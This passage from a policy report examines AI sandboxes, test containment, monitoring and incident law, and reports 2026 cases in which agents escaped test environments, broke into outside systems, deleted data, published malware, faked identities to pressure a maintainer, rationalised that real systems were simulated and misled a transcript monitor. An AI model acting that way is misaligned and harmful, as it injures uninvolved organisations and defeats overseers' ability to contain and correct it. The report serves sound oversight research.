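Utah offers more detail because it published its agreement with Doctronic. During the trial, the state introduced a stricter review threshold and a shorter drug list. Both limit what the AI can do unsupervised, so they plausibly reduced risk. But these changes don't show how many bad renewals the physicians caught, and a cautious regulator might have made them even if the physicians had caught none. In November 2026, Utah's AI office published a draft law on clinical AI, which is the kind of rule-making that supporters hope sandboxes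 will lead to. However, a draft informed by one company's experience may suit that company better than its competitors.

### Volunteers, small groups and short tests

Allen points out that volunteers give regulators a skewed picture of the market. A company whose product already complies with the law has little need for a sandbox, and a company that believes the law doesn't apply to it won't ask to join. The most reckless developers are probably in the second group. Screening applicants skews the picture further. The FCA accepted fewer than a third of its applicants and required them to have safeguards for consumers, so the companies it observed were probably more careful than average. Even if they caused no harm in the sandbox, that would be weak evidence about companies outside it.

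The groups are also small, with the FCA's averaging about 25 companies each. If 25 AI systems went through a sandbox and none showed a serious fault, the share of faulty systems among similar applicants could still be as high as 11%, by the same reasoning that applies to clean test runs. With all 118 companies, the upper limit would be 2.5%. Both limits rest on the generous assumption that each trial would expose any serious fault.

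Six months is too short for some harms to appear. A model that approves too many risky loans may look excellent at first, because most borrowers make their early payments. The defaults come a year or two later, when the company already has its exit report and perhaps many more customers. Short trials are better suited to faults that show up at once, such as a chatbot giving wrong dosages. To catch slower faults, the company would have to keep collecting data after release, and the regulator would need to compare the results with predictions from the trial.

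Regulators may also come to favour the companies they supervise, because they chose these companies, spent months helping them, and may look foolish if one fails. Allen, borrowing another scholar's word, warns that a regulator can become a "cheerleader". Such a regulator might also hesitate to share bad news with colleagues elsewhere. None of the studies above measured how often this happens, but the EU's rules do little to discourage it. Under Article 57, authorities must use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI". The article lists five aims for sandboxes, including legal certainty, regulatory learning and faster access to the market. Reducing harm is not one of the five, though the authorities do have a duty to find and mitigate risks.

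One remedy is to have someone else judge the results. On 4 December 2026, the EU's member states agreed a recommendation on sandboxes in all fields. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) described the proposal that preceded it as non-binding. The recommendation calls for procedures to stop experiments that could cause harm and encourages joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes (*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

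A good evaluation would be fairly easy to design. When more suitable companies apply than a sandbox can take at once, the authority could draw lots to decide who enters first. Researchers could then compare complaints, refunds and serious incidents between the early and late groups. Cornelli and colleagues made a similar comparison of capital, but the entry dates in their study were not random. The groups would still be too small to detect rare harms, and someone would have to record incidents the same way for both. Ordinary consumer harms, such as wrongly refused loans, are common enough that several countries might detect a difference by pooling their results.

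## Can an isolated test environment hold and reveal an agent's behaviour?

A regulatory sandbox limits how many real people a new system can affect. A test environment should keep that number at zero.

A tester can check whether an agent could break into a company's network by putting it in an imitation network made of virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones. Network rules determine which computers the agent can contact, and file permissions determine what it can read, change or delete. Its credentials, such as passwords and access keys, should work only on the imitation network. A time limit on the run matters because agents can be very persistent. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

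Even a well-sealed environment usually has one outside connection, because the model normally runs on its developer's servers and the agent's software has to exchange messages with them. The rules for outside testers in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) allow only this connection by default and require its keys to stay outside the environment.

The environment also records the run in a transcript of the agent's commands, their results, and any reasoning the model wrote down. Separate logs can show the network traffic. These records help only if someone reviews them. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs had ended.

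A test environment has to keep the agent's actions from reaching the outside world and reveal how the agent would behave in real use. It can do one without the other. For example, an agent locked in an empty virtual machine is harmless, but a tester watching it learns almost nothing about how it would behave in real use.

### Where containment failed in 2026

Cybersecurity tests put the most strain on containment because they tell an agent to attack something. In a common format called capture the flag, the tester hides a piece of information on another machine and asks the agent to retrieve it. Testers often switch off the filters that stop released models from helping with hacking, to measure what the model can do without them. The environment is then almost the only barrier between the agent and other people's computers.

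Several of these barriers failed in 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the company's later assessment, and on the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report*. The details of OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, come from Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The September case comes from IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) and Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The Meta case comes from the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

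| Case | What the testers assumed | Who set it up | Harm | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four cases from January 2026 | The models could not reach the internet | Irregular, an outside testing company, with Anthropic | Break-ins at outside organisations | Anthropic searched old transcripts |
| OpenAI, July | The isolated environment would hold | OpenAI | Break-ins at Hugging Face and other services | OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July |
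| AISI, July | Agents would use the open internet only to fetch tools | AISI | None found | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers |
| Meta, disclosed in August | The model could not reach the internet | An independent testing company working with Meta | A break-in at one outside system | Meta disclosed it |
| OpenAI, 20 September | The model could not reach the live internet, and monitoring would detect it if it did | OpenAI | The model reached a public chatbot service | OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes |

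Google also confirmed that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported in September 2026.

In Anthropic's cases, responsibility was split between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic's prompt told the model it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected, and neither company knew. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two. It wrote that checking every connection beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

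In the case with the worst damage, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. The registry's security systems removed the software in less than an hour. Anthropic and Irregular took much longer to notice any of the cases. The earliest of the three cases disclosed in July dated from April, and Anthropic began its search on 23 July, in response to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. When Anthropic first reported the cases, it had contacted two of the three victims, and neither had detected the intrusion.

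The January case, which Anthropic found last, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model tried to abandon the task when it could no longer reach its target, and tried seven more times later in the run. Giving it a working way to quit would have been a simple safeguard.

AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its environment internet access because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do, and attackers have that access. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. These were 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

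In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm but said it was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because avoiding it depended on people being alert. Its security team noticed the data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, through general network monitoring rather than monitoring designed for the test. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

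One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The 122 runs were therefore not independent.

OpenAI's July environment was meant to be sealed, but the models broke out. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that they also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune counted four affected services besides Hugging Face, while Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, counted four in all. Part of the problem was incomplete monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on training runs and internal use of frontier models, and had not monitored every run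 in which a model could use tools.

In September, OpenAI's monitoring detected a model's successful attempt to reach the internet, as OpenAI had assumed it would in its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe. But the automatic stop did not work, and according to Forkast the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert.

Checking the connection before each run would probably have prevented Anthropic's four cases and Meta's. It would not have helped at AISI, where the connection was deliberately open. It might not have helped at OpenAI in July either, because the weakness was in the barrier itself.

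### Realism against containment

A sealed environment can't reproduce everything an agent would meet in use. For example, an agent that books business trips can't use a real airline's website inside the environment, so the tester has to build an imitation. On the imitation, the last seat may never sell halfway through a booking and the login page may never change, and no annoyed hotel manager will write back. The agent could pass every test and still fail when any of these happens in use.

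One compromise is to give the agent a stored copy of the web. According to IANS, OpenAI routed the agent's traffic to such a copy in its September training task, which involved searching. This works for finding and reading pages, but it can't show what an agent would do if it could post, buy or send messages, which are the actions that can harm other people.

An open environment can reveal an agent's behaviour, but only by letting the harm happen. The 2026 accidents exposed behaviour that the planned tests had missed. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. The misconfigured environment created those conditions by accident, harming companies that had never agreed to take part.

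Security experts interviewed by Alspach called for a true air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside. "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump," said Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture. A developer can do this when testing its own model, though it is expensive. It is harder for an outside tester, because the developer would have to hand over a copy of its most valuable and most dangerous product to run inside the sealed system. If that copy were stolen, the theft could do more damage than the test.

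Testers can also allow limited network access, for instance by letting an agent download tools from a few listed sites but not create accounts or upload files. AISI already used such controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its simulated networks. It will also require staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. But each permitted site adds a possible way out, so containment is harder to check than under a complete ban.

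Switching off the safety filters also makes a test less like real use. This is reasonable when the purpose is to measure what a model can do, because attackers may find ways round the filters. But the result is then weak evidence of how often the released product would cause harm. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have triggered almost at the start of its first three incidents, while the instructions for the exercise were being processed.

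### When a model recognises a test

If the environment is not fully realistic, a model may also work out that it is in a test. It might then behave better than it would in use, so a clean result would overstate how safe it is. It might also behave worse, because it assumes that nothing it breaks is real.

Most of the evidence from Anthropic's investigation points to the second effect. The company simulated parts of the incidents and tested several models in them. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. In about three-quarters of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 wrote that the whole environment was simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but thought the people it dealt with were bots or actors. The two newer models also took harmful actions only after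 writing that the setting was fake.

They were right, since it was a simulation. The 31% and 33% are therefore poor estimates of how often these models would attack a real company. The automated tester also pushed the models towards misbehaviour, which probably raised the figures.

But a model's stated belief may not drive its behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the original incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding run were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system.

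These results led Anthropic to revise its account. In July it had written that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. By September it attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it.

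Anthropic built 12 scenarios to provoke biased reasoning and scored models from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more bias. The problem is not new, as models going back to the Claude 4 series of 2025 mostly had median scores of about 5 to 7, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had medians of 1. The company suspects that training contributes to one form of the bias. Models spend much of their training in simulated settings, so when they are unsure, they may lean towards concluding that a setting is simulated.

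Some evidence supports the first effect too. Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. If a model's answers depend on who appears to be watching, a tester can't assume that its behaviour under observation is typical.

Recognition of either kind weakens the statistics. Suppose a developer sees no failures in 10,000 runs, but the model recognised 90% of them as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 1,000 runs are evidence about real use, so by the rule of three the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the model recognised every run, the test gives no upper bound. The unrecognised runs may also be the least useful, because scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave are often contrived, which probably makes them the easiest to recognise.

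If a model behaves worse when it suspects a test, a clean result is stronger evidence than it appears and a failure is weaker evidence. Testers therefore need to know whether suspicion makes a model behave better or worse overall. They can vary how realistic a test looks and compare the results, as Anthropic did. But for the newer models, its replays of the real incidents mostly covered only a single step following another model's actions, which tests much less than letting a model choose its own actions for 30 hours.

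### Which repairs have been tested?

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then built a monitor that checks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. If it flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic tested the new monitor on the incidents and found that it caught the behaviour reliably, although the company had built it with those incidents in mind. The same exercise exposed a weakness in another monitor, which reads transcripts after a run. Reading a model's reasoning can help a monitor detect the model's plans, but Mythos 5's written reasoning mistakenly described the setting as simulated. The monitor relied on that description and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only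 the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

Anthropic also searched recent internal tests for escapes. In the tests run with its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to outside resources. It found that models had used various faulty settings, but without compromising anything outside the sandbox.

Outside testers working on unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow a set of practices. As Anthropic describes them, testers must:

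- verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed
- have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox
- confirm that the task can be solved
- watch the run live and end it if the agent leaves the permitted scope
- tell the model what it may and may not do, for example "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access"

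Some of these practices have indirect support, though none of the evidence here tests the practices themselves. When researchers edited the Opus 4.7 transcript to hint that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions may help. Impossible tasks also seem to encourage misbehaviour. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But AISI's agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed, so making tasks solvable will not remove the problem.

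In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It tightened isolation and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models above a certain capability used tools. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%.

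The escape on 20 September happened about a month later. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) described the earlier upgrades as insufficient. That is true of the isolation and the automatic stop, but the monitoring worked and raised an alert in 15 minutes.

OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the new arrangements later that month. Frontier models no longer have any live internet access during training, a rule that Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, linked to the series of incidents. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new environment, and they found weaknesses, including in the isolated machines and in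 the separation between tasks. This was the most demanding deliberate test that any of these repairs has faced, but it used OpenAI's current models, and the environment will have to contain later ones.

In November, OpenAI said that research jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a halt order stops a model's output within 35 seconds (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). With a working stop of that speed, the September run would have ended about 16 minutes after the escape instead of two and three-quarter hours, and almost all of those 16 minutes would have been detection time. But the September stop failed altogether rather than acting slowly, so regular drills that show how often the new one works would be more informative than its speed.

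OpenAI has also proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. The September incident shows the main weakness of safety cases, which is that they are only as good as the assumptions someone has checked. It also shows their use, because OpenAI had written down its assumptions and could see afterwards which one had failed.

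All these repairs are for developers and testers, but people who run agents on their own computers often depend on a sandbox too, and they usually can't tell whether it is working. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent products in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and found that many showed users that the agent was in a sandbox but not what condition the sandbox was in. They propose that regulators require products to display "sandbox health", such as the sandbox's age and any sign that the agent's activity has leaked out.

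Nobody has tested this proposal on users, and Feng and colleagues leave open which measurements to show. They warn that a poor choice could make a broken sandbox look secure. A display based on the intended settings would have shown Anthropic's test environments as isolated for months while they were connected to the internet. One based on actual network traffic could have shown the connection the first time a model used it.

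## What does monitoring after release catch?

Monitoring after release can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, because the model's users, who may number in the millions, now decide what it faces instead of the testers. By the time monitoring reveals these faults, they have usually begun to affect people.

Monitoring after release catches some malicious use. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a September 2026 report on malicious operations that the company's threat intelligence team found and disrupted over eight months. A report like this can't show what share of the attackers the team caught, because nobody knows how many it missed.

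### From an event to a repair

Suppose a bank's AI agent sends a payment to the wrong person. Before anyone can fix the fault, somebody has to record what the agent did, pick that record out of thousands, confirm that the payment was an error, and report it to an authority with the power to act. Some errors drop out at each step. If 80% of such errors leave a usable record, a monitor flags 60% of those, reviewers confirm three-quarters of the flags, and the bank reports half of the confirmed errors, the authority hears about 18 of every 100 errors. These figures are invented, but none is especially pessimistic.

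Logging can fail because an agent's work is often spread over several companies' computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists fragmented logs as a barrier to monitoring. It also mentions employees who use AI through personal accounts, which leaves the employer with no record.

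Flagging is easier to measure, and Anthropic measured it by replaying its first three break-ins against its existing monitors. One monitor, which checks each action in the company's coding tool before it runs, would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. The research model's run looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the monitor had instructions to allow. Another monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have flagged that run, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm.

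Reviewers then check the flagged cases, most of which will be false alarms if faults are rare. Even a careful reviewer may not know what the right answer was. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that it was unclear what anyone planned to do once a monitor found an anomaly.

A confirmed fault reaches an authority only if it meets a legal definition and the company recognises that it does. The authority or the company must then correct or withdraw the system. Stein and Dunlop wrote that incident reporting in health care works best when standard corrective actions follow. They also noted that accident investigations had sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. Both points suggest that a reporting system does little good where nobody has the means to act on the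 reports.

### What EU law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must also use the results in its risk management (Gauci, 2026, *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*).

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* deals with serious incidents. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes one of the following:

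- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

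The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is particularly useful for AI because a developer can replace a faulty model within minutes, and the fault may then be impossible to reproduce. The national authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. If both the provider and the authority use all the time allowed, the authority can act as late as 22 days after the provider learns of an ordinary incident.

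Under the amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), some reports go to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. Most of these are about systems a company has built on its own general-purpose model.

### When the EU duties start

Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed most of the Act's Chapter III requirements for high-risk systems, but these two articles are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concluded that the amendments brought the two duties forward for AI in certain regulated products.

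The duties may apply to almost no one yet. The rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are in Chapter III, so they don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The amended Article 111 applies the Act to high-risk systems released before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, it gives a company that began selling recruitment software in October 2026 no duty to report incidents unless it significantly redesigns the software after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

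A regulator might read the two articles more broadly, but the guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to explain the incident rules by 2 August 2025. 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) reports that the Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, is not due until 2 September 2027, 13 months after the duty to monitor formally began.

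Article 73 also leaves out most general-purpose agents, because a coding agent, for example, is not normally a high-risk system. Article 55 of the Act partly fills this gap. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", though it doesn't set a number of days.

### California, New York and Illinois

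California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", whatever their customers use the models for.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026, with the gaps described above | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
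| Trigger | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after learning of it | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it occurred |
| Shorter deadline | 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if the AI Office supervises the system; otherwise member states set penalties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

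Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It adds a requirement for independent audits.

New York gives companies much less time to report an incident than California does, but the two deadlines start at different moments. This matters because a company might take three weeks to determine that strange behaviour it discovered was a critical safety incident. In the EU, the deadline can start when the deployer learns of the incident, so a software supplier's time to report may begin when a hospital using its software finds out.

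Which incidents must be reported matters more than how quickly. California's definition includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also includes death or bodily injury caused by a loss of control or by unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A model that deceives its developer to escape controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic's four break-ins probably fall outside this definition, because they injured nobody and the company found no attempt to hide them. They would probably fall outside Article 73 as well, because they happened in tests rather than in a high-risk system on the market.

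The AI Office could fine a developer with €10 billion in worldwide turnover up to €300 million, whereas California's $1 million fine is less than an hour of that developer's revenue. The developer might still report promptly in California to avoid bad publicity, but the fine alone gives it little reason to.

### No agreed way to measure

The EU duty to monitor depends on companies knowing how to do it. In the spring of 2025, NIST held three workshops on monitoring, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues concluded from the workshops and papers that validated methods and common terms were still at an early stage. Participants said they often didn't know what to monitor. One of the papers warned that measures of performance could be misleading without standard metrics.

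Monitoring results are hard to compare when companies measure different things. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that advise patients. One reports complaints per thousand conversations, and the other reports the share of answers that its software flags as dangerous. Even if both monitor in good faith, a regulator can't tell from these numbers which chatbot is safer. Public databases of AI incidents are also hard to compare because each uses its own criteria. Workshop participants added that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers.

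NIST sorted monitoring into six kinds, from whether the system still works as intended to its effects on society. Monitoring of how people interact with a system took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected it. Such neglect would matter because a hospital could track its diagnostic tool's accuracy every day without noticing that its doctors had stopped checking the tool's answers. Gauci asks how regulators can tell whether a system is harming its users if methods for monitoring those effects remain underdeveloped.

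The NIST report surveys opinions and papers, so it doesn't measure how well any particular monitor works. It is good evidence that practitioners lack shared standards, but weaker evidence that monitoring fails, because a company can plant faults to test how well its own monitor catches them, even if no one else uses the same test.

### What Anthropic's search found, and what it missed

The most detailed public example of monitoring at scale is Anthropic's 2026 search of its own transcripts. The transcripts came from tests and training, not customers, but the company searched them the way it would monitor a released product, with automated scans followed by closer reading.

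On 23 July Anthropic began its first search, of 141,006 test runs. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next. The earliest dated from April and went undetected for about three months because nobody had looked before the search, which found it within a day or so.

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months because the first search left out the set of transcripts that contained it. The company came across that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. A more sensitive monitor would not have helped, because it would not have been run on those transcripts. The company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly. Checking the records against a list of every test environment might have been slower but more complete.

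Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 1.9%, for Claude to read. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed roughly 400 years of full-time work to read them.

Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to check for incidents beyond the four it already knew about, and found no others as serious. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) incorrectly reported that the scan had been needed to find those four.

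The scan found all four known incidents, which is a useful check on its sensitivity, but with so few cases the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 40%. Anthropic also designed the scan after studying those four, so it may be better at finding similar incidents than others. And because Claude did the close reading, the reviewer may have shared blind spots with the models it reviewed. Another of Anthropic's monitors had already accepted Mythos 5's mistaken claim that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic could have estimated the detection rate better by planting invented break-ins of different kinds among the 481 million transcripts.

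The first search probably wouldn't have started when it did if OpenAI hadn't disclosed its own models' break-in two days earlier. This is a strong argument for publishing incident reports, or at least sharing them quickly among developers. California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests, and the state office that receives them will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. If OpenAI had reported the break-in only to that office, in confidence, Anthropic might have kept running its misconfigured tests for months.

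### Reports about medical devices

Mandatory reporting has a longer record in medicine. US manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, including those that use AI. The reports go into a public database.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports on roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. There were 943 reports, or about one per device over up to 14 years, and nearly all concerned a handful of products. The database can't show whether most of the devices were very safe or whether hospitals and manufacturers failed to notice or report faults. It also doesn't record how often doctors use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

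The reports that do arrive often contain too little information to be useful. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that the AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 (25%), and that another 148 (34%) didn't include enough information to tell.

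One problem is that the system was designed for hardware. A broken infusion pump is obvious to the nurse who uses it. But if an AI tool misses a small tumour on a scan, the doctor may miss it too, and when the cancer appears a year later, the doctor and patient may not connect it with the software. Babic and colleagues also point out that the reports are poorly suited to gradual faults, such as a tool becoming less accurate as a hospital's patients change, because no single event prompts anyone to file one.

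The EU will depend on a similar system. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and leaves deaths and injuries to existing device rules. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the device rules will also miss gradual faults unless they are adapted.

### What nobody can see

A monitor has to read what people type, and some of it is very private. Business customers often insist that an AI company keep none of their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines such "zero data retention" with automated monitoring for misuse. The monitoring can catch an attack while it is happening, but once the data are gone, nobody can search for a fault it missed. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after a month, it could not have found the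 January break-in when it did, in August.

Sharing records is harder than keeping them. Rao and colleagues note that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that even the times of an agent's actions can help identify its user. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom. They mention the narrower option of monitoring usage only in businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This has some appeal, since a company using an agent to make payments has a weaker claim to privacy than a teenager asking a chatbot about depression, and the agent's mistakes can cost other people money.

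Privacy rules leave a developer some choice about what to record, but publishing a model's weights removes that choice, because anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machine. The developer gets no logs from those copies, can't close a user's account and can't force anyone to install a safer version. NIST's report lists the effects of open-weight models as hard to capture. A company that deploys one can still monitor its own service, and the EU's duties apply to the company if it provides a high-risk system. If a criminal runs the model privately, the only evidence is likely to come from the victims.

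Most monitoring also relies on companies to report on themselves. Participants in NIST's workshops cited a "lack of incentives to report incidents", and a public report can bring lawsuits and bad press. The laws try to change this with fines, but their deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident, so a company that avoids looking has less to report. Article 72 partly addresses this by making monitoring itself mandatory, but without agreed methods, a regulator will find it hard to prove that a company's monitoring was inadequate.

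Reports from outsiders can help. California's law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks and requires a way for the public to report incidents. But outsiders can report only what they notice, and the first two companies that Anthropic contacted after its break-ins had noticed nothing.

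## Do independent audits find faults and get them fixed?

Independent auditors are outsiders with access to a company's inner workings, so they can look for faults without waiting for a public failure. They do find faults in AI systems, sometimes within weeks, but there is much less evidence that anyone then fixes them.

An audit starts with its scope, meaning what the auditor will examine. For a bank's AI agent that handles refunds, the scope might be only last year's refunds, or also the staff who are supposed to check them. The auditor then needs criteria specific enough to check, such as whether the agent sends fewer than one refund in 1,000 to the wrong customer, because nobody can audit whether it is "safe".

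Next, the bank and the auditor agree on what the auditor can access. The auditor would want the payment records, permission to send test requests to the agent, and time with the employees who handle complaints. The tests might include recalculating a random sample of refunds by hand and submitting a few fraudulent claims to see whether the agent pays them. The auditor writes up the findings, and the bank normally checks the draft for factual errors and confidential details before publication. Some months later, someone should check whether the bank has fixed the faults.

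A company's comments on a draft audit can correct errors or soften the findings. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR described the process in an appendix and judged that Anthropic's redactions to the public version were justified on balance. Readers can't check that judgement because they can't see what Anthropic removed.

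### Questions, records and weights

Which faults an auditor can find depends on whether the auditor can query the model, read the company's records and interview its staff, or examine the model's weights.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | Set it tasks and read the results | Common faults in the version tested | Rare faults, and behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test |
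| Records and staff | Read transcripts and logs, interview employees | Past failures, gaps in monitoring, broken procedures | Anything that nobody recorded or mentions |
| Weights | Examine and alter the model's internal workings | Hidden abilities, signs that the model recognises a test | Faults outside the model, such as a wrong network setting |

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that auditors increasingly need access to a model's weights because a deceptive model that recognises a test could appear harmless. With the weights, an auditor can look for the internal activity that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and rerun the test. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. Testers used this technique, called steering, on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Steering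 isn't conclusive, because suppressing one pattern of activity may disturb others.

Auditors can examine records and question staff to learn how the company around the model works. For its 2025 review, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Interviews can reveal habits that documents probably don't mention, such as everyone ignoring a certain alarm.

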